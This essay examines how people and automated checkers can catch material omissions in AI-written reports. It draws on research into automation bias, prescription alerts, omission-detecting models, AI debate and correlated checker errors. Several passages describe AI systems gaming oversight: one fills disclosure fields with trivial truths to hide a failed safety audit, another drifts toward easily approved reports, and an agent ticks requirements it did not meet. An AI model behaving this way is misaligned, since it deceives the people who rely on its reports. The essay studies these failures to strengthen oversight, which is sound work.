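One part of his argument applies directly to selective reporting. Experiments with judges, law students and members of the public suggest that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, so an official may not make up for a factor that it ignores. A judge who sees a risk score thinks more about risk and less about everything else. Similarly, a briefing full of delivery figures may lead an executive to treat the renewal as a question about deliveries.

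Green concludes that adding a human reviewer can make matters worse, because it reassures the public and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to staff with little power. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

His evidence is strong against the idea that any official in the loop is a safeguard, but weaker against the idea that officials need more time, because few of the studies he describes varied how much time people had. Most of those studies also concern predictive scores rather than written reports. He mentions one encouraging exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

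Passi and Singh place more weight on resources. They want organisations to give reviewers dedicated time, training and staff, and to decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo the work. Otherwise, they warn, reviewers may take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent. Their fieldwork shows how these problems arise but doesn't measure how common they are.

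Readers may also prefer the agreeable version. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors such as age and sex, and those who favoured automation missed more errors. An executive who has already promised the board a renewal has an even stronger reason not to look for problems, and might use an extra hour to find reasons to dismiss the failed audit.

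### What an extra hour would find

How much another hour helps with the supplier briefing depends on where the audit is and who is looking:

- **The audit is somewhere in the 400 pages.** At a page a minute, an hour covers 60 pages. If the audit takes up one page and the executive reads at random, the chance of finding it is 15%, compared with 1.5% for a six-minute check. An executive who thinks to search for "safety audit" could find it in a minute.
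- **The audit is in another department's system.** Rereading the 400 pages won't help. A five-minute call to the head of operations might, if the executive thinks to ask about safety.
- **The file gives only an inspection code.** The executive may read the right page and move on. Someone who knows the codes would need seconds.
- **The executive finds the audit but the decision belongs to someone else.** The hour helps only if that person listens.
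- **The executive has 200 briefings to check.** Spread evenly, an extra hour gives each one 18 seconds, too little to open a file and read it.

### Where attention is the main limit

The claim that limited attention is the problem is strongest when someone receives many reports on a familiar subject, can open the records, and has the power to act. An inbox summary is an everyday example. If it leaves out a landlord's email about a rent increase, the user could open the email, understand it at once and reply. The only obstacle is that reading every email would defeat the purpose of the summary.

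More time may not be enough to check a summary of a tenancy agreement, because a user who read the whole agreement might still not recognise an unusual clause. A friend who knows housing law would help more than extra time.

The main constraint on officials varies with their rank. A benefits officer who sees only a claimant's score, and needs a supervisor's approval to depart from it, mainly lacks access and authority. A minister can demand the file, call in a specialist and reverse the decision, but has time to do this for only a few of the submissions that arrive each week.

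Chief executives can order a department to open its records, pay for expertise and stop a contract. They can therefore remove most limits other than attention in any case they choose to pursue, but they first have to notice that the case needs pursuing.

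## Can better presentation and rules make the same attention go further?

Executives have limited time, but a firm can change what each report requires of them. It can print a note, make the reader respond to it, or write a rule that blocks the decision. A specialist eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai used all three with its doctors.

The hospital's software checked about 2.56 million outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024 and flagged 123,914 of them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* counts the flagged prescriptions that the hospital never issued.

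| Type of flag | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write a reason for keeping it | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

Making doctors respond may not explain all of the difference between the 1% and 54% rates, because the hospital used different types of flag for different errors. Drugs that didn't match the diagnosis mostly got reminders, because the hospital considered those errors low-risk, while wrong doses and quantities mostly got warnings. Doctors may have ignored the reminders partly because they cared less about those errors or disagreed with the software.

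One children's nasal spray accounted for 14.3% of all flags. Doctors had left the dose at the adult setting, a mistake that took seconds to correct, and 85% of these prescriptions were stopped. If all of these flags were warnings, about 43% of the other warnings led to a stopped prescription.

The mandatory flag is a hard stop, so the 96.91% mostly reflects the software blocking prescriptions rather than doctors heeding the warning, although 106 prescriptions somehow got through. The figure also doesn't show that the software was right. The study had no independent standard for judging the flags and didn't follow the patients, so blocking a good prescription counts as a success.

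Blocking a prescription by mistake can delay treatment that a patient needs. In an American trial, clinicians who met a "nearly hard stop" when prescribing a blood thinner together with a certain antibiotic dropped the order 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group, according to Penn Medicine. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had been given a needed drug too late, though none were harmed.

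Hard stops often include an override for such cases. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes versions that let a clinician continue after a substantial step, such as a call to a pharmacist. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that anyone who bypasses a block record their name, their reason, the evidence for it and what must happen next. Without that record, people under pressure will soon treat the block as optional.

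### A block on the supplier contract

The firm in the supplier example could program its contracts system to block any renewal unless the audit register shows a passed safety audit. This would have stopped the renewal even though the briefing omitted the failed audit and the executive suspected nothing. The contracts system has to check the register directly, because if it relied on the briefing, the AI system that omitted the audit would also control whether the renewal was blocked.

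Such a rule takes none of the executive's attention until it is triggered. The Shanghai hospital's mandatory flags appeared on about one prescription in 750. At that rate, an executive with 200 decisions a day would meet a block about every four days and would have time to spend an hour on it. A firm that wrote a block for every conceivable problem would lose this advantage, and its managers would start asking for exemptions.

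A rule can fail without anyone noticing, as the one for the nasal spray did. Until April 2024, the software flagged two to four wrong doses of the spray a month. The ordering system used "2" to mean two sprays in each nostril, but the checking software treated it as two sprays in total, the correct dose for a young child. Pharmacists found the mismatch and corrected the rule, and in May the software flagged 3,022 doses. Doctors had probably been ordering double doses for thousands of children a month without the software flagging them.

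A firm's safety rule could fail in much the same way if the register listed the failed audit under the factory's owner instead of the supplier. The executive might then be worse off than without the rule, because everyone would assume that someone had checked safety. Finding the error in Shanghai took people who understood both the drug and the software, but they had to correct the rule only once, and the correction applied to every later prescription.

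### Alerts that kept working

A firm can't write a block for every problem, so it will still need some warnings that people read. Warnings can keep their effect for years if they are rare and specific.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert at Sanford Health, an American hospital and clinic group. Some people carry a gene variant that slows the breakdown of ibuprofen and similar painkillers, which raises the risk of side effects such as bleeding. The alert appears only when a clinician prescribes one of these drugs to a patient whose genetic test shows the variant. It appeared 2,361 times between May 2020 and December 2024, or about 42 times a month across the group.

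Clinicians accepted 60% of the alerts in 2020, 64% in 2021, 66% in 2022, 62% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. The rate stayed at or above 60% even though the number of alerts grew by almost half between 2021 and 2024. Most of the drug alerts described earlier had far lower acceptance rates.

The clinicians also seem to have read the alerts. They accepted 96.1% of them when the patient had never had a prescription for these painkillers, 70.8% when the last prescription was more than 409 days old, and 25.1% when it was more recent. Clinicians have good reason to continue a drug that a patient has been taking without trouble. At the Alabama hospital, by contrast, doctors overrode allergy alerts at almost the same rate whether or not the patient had taken the drug before.

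Rarity may not be the only reason clinicians accepted the alert. The alert removed the painkiller by default, so keeping the drug took a deliberate choice, and Sanford's clinicians had all completed compulsory training in genetics. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which of these mattered most. It's also unclear whether accepting the alert helped patients. The most common response was to drop the painkiller and prescribe nothing in its place, and the study didn't record how those patients did.

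Massmann and colleagues suggest silencing the alert for about a year after a clinician has decided to continue the drug. A firm could similarly warn the executive once about a supplier's failed audit and stay quiet on later orders unless the supplier failed another audit.

### What a better display changed

Warnings and blocks deal with problems that somebody anticipated. To catch other problems, the executive has to examine the report, and a good display might make that faster or more reliable.

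Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this for Microsoft with an agent that finds information on the web. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

In the first study, people used the agent's existing display, a long log of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state, which affects the price. As with the supplier briefing, nothing about the final figure looked odd.

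The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work, each with its own set of tasks:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. People caught 39% of the wrong answers.
- A short text linked its claims to screenshots. People caught 52%.
- A specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People caught 65%.

People spent about 525 seconds per task with the specification, compared with 390 with each of the others, so the extra time may explain some of its advantage. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the supplier review would also look reasonable, because it would show the agent opening and checking each of the delivery, price and quality records.

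In the third study, the researchers compared the standard display with one that added the specification to the full log and linked the two. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The effect sizes in the table are Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. A g of about 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

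| | Standard display | New display | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The small gain in accuracy is less useful than it looks, because the new display did not help people catch more errors. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from two fewer cases in which someone rejected a correct answer. With the new display, people found errors faster but felt surer about the ones they missed.

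With 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance. If it is real, it would shorten the executive's six-minute check by about 15%. The executive could then check almost six of the 200 reports each day instead of five, or about 3% instead of 2.5%. But if extra confidence led the executive to stop checking sooner, it could easily cancel the gain.

The new display also depended on the agent's own account of its work. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand, but they gave a requirement a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. They suspect the ticks helped to raise people's confidence. In a supplier briefing, the same system that left out the audit would supply the tick beside "supplier records reviewed".

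People in this third study could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. An executive who had to redo an agent's work would gain little from having one.

### Making every report answer the same questions

Several participants wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found, and which sources it had never opened. A firm could require every briefing to include this information, with fields for evidence against the recommendation, sources not consulted, and disagreement among people who know the supplier.

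Other professions have long had rules about what a report must contain. American intelligence estimates can include the dissent of an agency that disagrees, and many hospitals have staff use fixed headings when they hand over patients. The format alone doesn't guarantee that the writer includes anything useful or that anyone reads it, and the Shanghai hospital has data on both problems.

Doctors there wrote a reason for keeping 25,844 flagged prescriptions, and 97% of those went ahead. If a pharmacist was online, the software sent them the reason, but the prescription went ahead unless they responded within 30 seconds. Pharmacists received only 1,384 of these cases and didn't respond in time to 295 of them, so in most cases the doctor only had to write a reason.

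Many of the reasons may have been good, since pharmacists approved about 80% of the cases they decided in time. But a field that accepts any answer doesn't filter out poor reasons, and doctors at the Alabama hospital admitted that they often chose a meaningless reason to get past an alert.

An AI system that had learned to win approval could fill in the supplier briefing like this:

- **Evidence against renewal:** Two deliveries in March arrived a day late.
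- **Sources not consulted:** The supplier's marketing brochures.
- **Disagreement:** One buyer would prefer monthly invoices.

All three entries could be true. To the executive, it would look as if a search for problems had found only trivial ones, and they might trust the briefing more than one without these fields.

Narrow questions are harder to evade. Suppose the briefing must give the result of the supplier's latest safety audit, and the only permitted answers are "passed", "failed", "no audit exists" and "not searched". To leave out the failed audit, the system would have to make a false statement, which anyone with access to the register could disprove. The last two answers also deal with a problem in the economic models of disclosure, where readers couldn't tell whether a silent sender was hiding bad news or had none to report.

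Somebody has to think of each question in advance, and every question adds to the reading. Ten fields at three seconds each would take 30 seconds per briefing, or 100 minutes for 200 briefings, which is more than three times the executive's daily allowance. It would be better for software to check the fields and show the executive only the exceptions, which are answers of "failed" or "not searched".

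Open questions are still useful for the few decisions that an executive examines personally. If the only evidence against a three-year contract is two late deliveries, the executive can ask what else the system looked at. An executive who gets 200 briefings a day can't do this often.

### Putting the most important reports first

If the executive can check only five reports, it matters a great deal which five. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue for checking an action before it happens if it has serious consequences, is hard to undo, or will affect other people, or if uncertainty is high. A payment, for example, needs to be checked before it goes out.

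Suppose that 10 of the day's 200 decisions could each lose the firm $1 million if its briefing hid a serious fault, and the other 190 could each lose it $5,000. If each briefing has a 5% chance of hiding such a fault, the expected loss across all the decisions is $547,500.

| | Expected loss in the five reports checked | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Five reports chosen at random | about $13,700 | 2.5% |
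| Five of the ten largest decisions | $250,000 | 46% |

In this example, ranking decisions lets the same half-hour of checking cover about 18 times as much expected loss as choosing at random, a far larger gain than the new display achieved. But coverage still falls as the number of reports grows. If the firm makes ten times as many decisions of each kind, five checks on the largest ones cover only 4.6% of the expected loss, though that is still 18 times as much as five random checks would cover.

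The calculation also assumes that someone knows which decisions are large. Leaving out the failed audit makes the briefing on the supplier renewal look routine, and if the reporting system also ranks the decisions, it may mark the renewal as routine for the same reason. The omission can then keep the report from the person who might have found out about the audit.

A firm can avoid some of this by ranking on facts that the reporting system doesn't supply, such as the value of the contract, its length and the penalty for leaving early. A three-year contract would then rank near the top even if its briefing was reassuring. But these facts don't measure hidden danger, so a cheap contract with an unsafe factory would stay near the bottom, and the executive would learn about the factory only through a rule or a colleague.

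Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI products separate the two jobs. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. They could clearly identify records of the agent's activity in 37 documents, the position of checkpoints in only six, and whether the checker was independent of the agent in only four. Developers may have controls that they don't describe publicly.

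How a system asks for attention also matters. Jarmak built a group of coding agents that interrupt her only for suspected wrong decisions and questions of scope or trust. In each message, the agents have to state what is at stake, ask something she can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why they can't decide for themselves. These messages resemble the plans that Claude Code's users were fairly willing to reject. She hasn't measured whether this approach saves time or catches more mistakes. In the supplier case, the system would also have to identify the failed audit as worth an interruption.

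### The case for supporting the people who check

All these designs eventually require a person to judge some cases, such as when a block is triggered, a field is marked "failed", or a large contract reaches the top of the list. Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on AI weakens the abilities this person needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation in 1983.

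They also fear that poor checking could make the systems worse. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve fluent summaries, the system could learn to produce more reports that are easy to approve, without anyone intending it. This is plausible, but they haven't shown that it has happened.

Their remedies need action from employers as well as software developers:

- **Deliberate friction.** The reader writes down a view before seeing the system's recommendation, or answers a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
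- **Rotation.** People move between tasks, and between working with AI and without it.
- **Skill maintenance.** People regularly do the underlying work themselves.
- **Planted errors.** The employer inserts known mistakes into some outputs. Anyone who misses them gets a break, a change of task or more training.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act partway through a plan that the user must keep in mind. They accept that better tools are part of the solution, but think tools can't restore lost skills or relieve a reader's fatigue. They also admit that monitoring how carefully people check is a form of workplace surveillance.

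Of these remedies, friction has the best evidence. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment with 199 people in which making them think before accepting an AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong answers, while explanations did not. People liked the most effective versions least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text. Specific questions are harder to answer without checking. The executive can answer "Have you reviewed this contract?" with one click, but has to look in the register to answer "What was the date and result of the last safety audit?"

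Mitchell and colleagues' position paper doesn't estimate how much time its proposals would take, but rough figures are easy to work out. If writing down a view takes two minutes, doing it for 200 reports takes almost seven hours. Even if the executive does it only for the reports they check, each check grows from six minutes to eight, and the half-hour covers fewer than four reports instead of five. A check that used to find half of the omissions would then have to find two-thirds to catch as many as before. The added friction may well improve checks that much on a large contract, but it is a poor use of time on a small one.

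Maintaining skills takes more time. Reading one 400-page supplier file without help, at a page a minute, takes six hours and 40 minutes, which is the executive's checking time for 13 working days. A purchasing specialist could do this reading instead, and every executive in the firm could consult the specialist when a block was triggered or a briefing seemed to lack detail. Rotation needs several people who can do the same job, which a ministry or a large company can usually arrange.

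An ordinary user reading a summary of a tenancy agreement has no specialist to consult and no colleague to take over. They could still write down their worries before reading it, which takes a minute and might remind them to ask about the deposit. Any further safeguard would have to come from the company that provides the summary, such as a rule that every summary must state the rent, the deposit, the notice period and any charge for leaving early.

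## Can other AI systems do the checking?

A purchasing specialist can read one 400-page file for the executive but can't read 200 a day, whereas a second AI system could. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. But those commands were visible on the screen, whereas a checker for omissions has to find something that isn't in the briefing.

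For the supplier contract, it would work like this:

1. The checker reads the briefing and all 400 pages of records.
2. It lists the facts in the records that the briefing leaves out. There will be thousands.
3. It estimates how likely each fact is to change the decision. The failed safety audit should rank near the top, and a change of delivery driver near the bottom.
4. It passes on only the facts that score above a threshold, each with a link to the page it came from. If none do, the executive hears nothing.

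The checker's links lead to pages that the original briefing left out, unlike the source links in the briefing itself. The executive only has to read one page and decide whether it matters, rather than search for a problem that nobody has mentioned. That might take one minute instead of six.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose 5% of the day's 200 briefings, or 10, contain a material omission, and the checker flags 80% of those and 10% of the 190 sound briefings. The executive then receives 8 true flags and 19 false ones.

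| | False alarm rate of 10% | False alarm rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 8 | 8 |
| False flags | 19 | 38 |
| Share of flags that are true | 30% | 17% |
| Time to check every flag, at 6 minutes each | 2 hours 42 minutes | 4 hours 36 minutes |
| Time to check every flag, at 1 minute each | 27 minutes | 46 minutes |
| True flags reached in half an hour, at 6 minutes each | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| True flags reached in half an hour, at 1 minute each | 8 | about 5 |

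Five briefings chosen at random would contain 0.25 material omissions on average, so even at six minutes a flag, the first checker helps the executive find about six times as many omissions as random selection would. At one minute a flag, the executive can review all 27 flags. If the false alarm rate doubles, the checker still finds the same eight omissions, but the executive runs out of time before reaching three of them.

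The share of flags that are true also depends on how common omissions are:

share of flags that are true = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of briefings with a material omission, s is the share of those that the checker flags, and f is the false alarm rate. If the reporting system improves until only 1% of briefings have a material omission, the same checker's flags are true only 7.5% of the time. An executive who meets twelve false alarms for every real one may well start to dismiss them all, as many doctors do with drug alerts. A firm that improves its reporting system may therefore have to raise the checker's threshold as well, and accept that it will miss more.

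The checker also misses 2 of the 10 omissions, which are in the 173 briefings it doesn't flag. An executive who could check only five briefings anyway loses almost nothing by ignoring those 173. But a manager who used to read every file and stops because the checker is running could end up worse informed.

### How well models find omissions

The best measurements come from hospitals, where language models already summarise patient records and doctors can say which missing facts mattered. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 statements the record didn't support.

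To build their own checker, they compared the notes from 5,000 hospital stays with the summary a doctor had written at the end of each stay, and trained a model to predict which sentences a doctor would have included. For a new AI-written summary, the model picks the 100 most important sentences in the record, and a language model checks which of them the summary does not cover. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

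Lin and colleagues compared this checker with one that used a language model to judge importance directly. For each of 25 summaries, each checker proposed the ten omissions it ranked as most important. Two doctors reviewed the omissions without knowing which checker had proposed them.

| | Importance learned from doctors' past summaries | Importance judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed omissions that at least one doctor confirmed | 56.4% | 33.2% |
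| Proposed omissions that both doctors confirmed | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Both checkers used the same model to decide whether the summary covered a sentence, so the gap comes from how they ranked importance. A firm with years of briefings written by people could train a checker the same way. But if its buyers never mentioned safety audits in those briefings, the checker would learn to rank them as unimportant.

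The doctors often disagreed with each other. Among the omissions that at least one doctor confirmed, both confirmed about half of those flagged by the first checker and a fifth of those flagged by the second. Importance is partly a matter of opinion, so no checker can match the judgment of both readers when they disagree.

If nearly every summary lacks something doctors consider meaningful, as the 24 out of 25 result suggests, a checker that flags every such gap will flag nearly everything. To flag only a few reports, it has to apply a stricter test: whether the missing fact would probably have changed a decision. The doctors in this study weren't asked to judge that.

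Lin and colleagues also couldn't say what share of all the important omissions their checker found, because the doctors would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient to find the rest. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimated that share by using GPT-5 to label the omissions. Their checker, built on the smaller GPT-5-mini, scores each sentence of the record for importance and for how well the summary covers it. They set a cut-off for each score so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions go unflagged.

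The checker flagged 89% to 92% of the omissions, but only by flagging a lot of text. On short records, it flagged between 26% and 29% of the sentences. On three collections of longer documents, which averaged between 115 and 359 sentences, it flagged 62% to 72%. At that rate, it would flag at least 248 of the supplier's 400 pages for the executive to read.

Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians look for missing information in AI-written summaries, with the checker's flags in 37 reviews and without them in 38.

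| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% (difference may be chance) |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or the checker flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79% counts every flag on the screen, whether or not the clinician paid attention to it, so the improvement in what clinicians took in may be much smaller. The clinicians in the first column found only half of the omissions, even though they knew they were looking for them, had the record in front of them and spent over 11 minutes on each review. Some of the "missed" omissions were probably facts that GPT-5 classed as important and the clinicians didn't. The records in this part of the study were fairly short, so a lack of reading time seems unlikely to explain all the misses. The flags may have helped partly by pointing to things that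 the clinicians had read without noticing.

A firm can make the checker's job easier by telling it what to look for. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested whether a model can tell if a meeting summary covers a particular fact. They took 80 summaries, made a copy of each with the fact removed, and scored every version for how likely it was to have an omission. To get the score, they changed the fact in the source and measured how much this lowered the probability the model assigned to the summary. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact.

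This method ranked a summary with the omission above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%, and the best method that only compared texts reached 64%. But when Karkehabadi and colleagues corrected for how harmless rewording changes the score, the result fell to between 59% and 62%. Much of the signal came from wording rather than meaning. The four models were small and fairly old, so stronger ones may do better.

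*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested how well language models spot text deleted from a document. They did poorly, and fewer deletions made the task harder, so a model checking a briefing may miss a single omitted audit. The models improved substantially when a placeholder marked each deletion. A required field in a briefing, such as one for the result of the latest safety audit, marks an omission in much the same way.

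### A traffic light beside the advice

A checker can also rate a report without saying what is wrong with it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

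Half the trial's design resembles the team's 2025 trial, in which planted errors alone lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. This time every physician faced the errors, but one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light based on how confident three models from different developers were in each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if it reached 100%.

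The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain for cues that take a second to read, though the interval includes very small effects.

The same physicians got both cues, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light may have led them to return to the bad recommendations, or the accuracy figure may have made them more careful with everything. The difference matters for an executive with 200 briefings, who could use a traffic light to find the few that need attention. With only a general reminder that the system makes mistakes, the executive would have to take a little more care with all 200.

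The errors were also wrong advice rather than omissions. A model with medical knowledge can find reasons to doubt a diagnosis by reading the case, but the supplier briefing alone gives a model no sign that something is missing, so the raters would need the 400 pages too. The executive wouldn't know from a red light on the briefing to look for a safety audit, so a flag that names the missing fact would save more time.

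### Reports that argue with each other

Instead of a neutral checker, the firm could have two systems read the full record. One argues for renewing the contract and the other argues against it, each can answer the other, and the executive decides. The system arguing against renewal has good reason to bring up the failed audit, because it is the best argument available. The executive also sees both sides, which the students in Brenner and colleagues' experiments needed but weren't shown.

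Researchers call this debate. They usually compare it with a single AI adviser that argues for an answer they assign, and that answer is right about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether statements about COVID-19 were true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technical subjects in experiments with 507 people in total, some judging alone and others in groups.

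| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. One-sided advice can do more harm than is apparent from the averages. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end.

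Debate improves judgements modestly. About 30% of judgements in one study and 42% in the other were still wrong afterwards. Carro and colleagues had deliberately recruited about half their judges from people with mistaken beliefs about the subject, which explains the low starting accuracy and makes the 57.6% reached after debate a better result than it looks. They got a larger improvement, from 45.8% to 65.3%, by combining several people's votes and weighting each vote by the person's confidence, but that takes the attention of several people instead of one.

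Neither experiment involved a fact buried in a long file. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work that comes closer, in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The supplier case is like the first situation, since the executive won't read the 400 pages.

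Judging a debate takes a lot of attention. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, so an executive with half an hour a day could judge two. Carro and colleagues limited each side to three turns of 100 words, or 600 words per debate. At 240 words a minute, each debate would take two and a half minutes to read, and debates on 200 reports would take more than eight hours. An executive might reasonably ask for opposed reports on a three-year contract, but not on a routine purchase such as stationery.

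Letting another AI system give the verdict would save human attention, but debate might then no longer improve accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. It also appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that difference may be due to chance.

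### Does the better arguer win?

A contest rewards the side that convinces the judge, which may not be the side with the facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to worry about this. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere first published the study in June. It covers 18,978 text conversations in which a person or an AI system tried to change someone's mind.

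The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the subjects, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved people's opinions further, by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

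AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

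This is worrying for opposed reports, and perhaps even more so for ordinary reports. A briefing with 30 favourable facts about a supplier may convince an executive through quantity alone, even if each one is trivial.

But Hackenburg and colleagues studied one persuader at a time, with no opponent to point out what was false or missing. A debate adds an opponent who can do this and can be just as persuasive. AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though this helps little if an executive signs a contract the same afternoon.

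Having an opponent argue the other side only partly solves the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 62% of human judges sided with the debater whose argument exploited a common bias, and few mentioned any bias when explaining their choice.

A firm can give both sides the same short word limit, so that neither gains an advantage by writing more. It can also make each side name the single fact most likely to change the decision and link it to the record. The executive can confirm a one-sentence claim such as "The supplier failed a factory safety audit this spring" in a minute, without judging who argued better.

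### When checkers make the same mistakes

A second AI checker helps less if it overlooks the same things as the first, which may happen because AI models learn from much the same text. Two checkers that each miss 20% of omissions would both miss only 4% if they erred independently, but more if they tend to miss the same ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means the models always erred together. Correlations between human forecasters usually range from 0.1 to 0.3.

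For two equally good checkers whose misses have a correlation of r,

chance that both miss = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

where q is the chance that either one misses. The same formula works for the chance that both correctly leave a sound briefing alone. Suppose the executive hears about a briefing if either checker flags it:

| | Omissions flagged, out of 10 | False flags, out of 190 sound briefings |
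|---|---|---|
| One checker | 8 | 19 |
| Two checkers, unrelated errors | 9.6 | 36 |
| Two checkers, errors correlated at 0.77 | 8.4 | 23 |

At the average correlation in that study, the second checker finds less than half an extra omission a day and adds four false alarms. This may be too pessimistic, because a surprising election result makes every forecaster wrong at once, whereas any checker can read the failed audit in the record. Still, *SLMJury* (2026) found a similarly small gain when small models judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model 89.55%.

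Using models from different developers should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. But they also overlap more between models that are individually accurate, so a firm that buys the two most accurate models may find that both fail on the same cases.

A checker might also overlook omissions made by a closely related model. If the model that wrote the briefing ranked the audit as unimportant, the checker may rank it low for the same reasons. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their own results, because GPT-5 labelled the omissions and a smaller related model looked for them. Ordinary users are especially exposed, since the company that summarises the tenancy agreement would probably also supply the checker.

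Such mistakes tend to favour the report. In 14 of the 20 settings tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the AI judges' errors were endorsements of wrong answers. If checkers for omissions have the same bias, they will more often approve a bad briefing than raise a false alarm about a good one. The executive would not notice that a checker was flagging too little, though they would notice too many false alarms.

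### Giving the checker its own access, and testing it

Even a very good checker can't find the audit if it never receives the page it's on. Suppose the reporting system sends the checker the briefing and only 30 of the 400 pages, which it selects itself. If the audit isn't among them, the checker will report in good faith that the briefing covers everything important. The firm should therefore connect the checker directly to the original records, as it would connect a hard stop to the audit register. If purchasing and safety keep separate files, the checker needs both.

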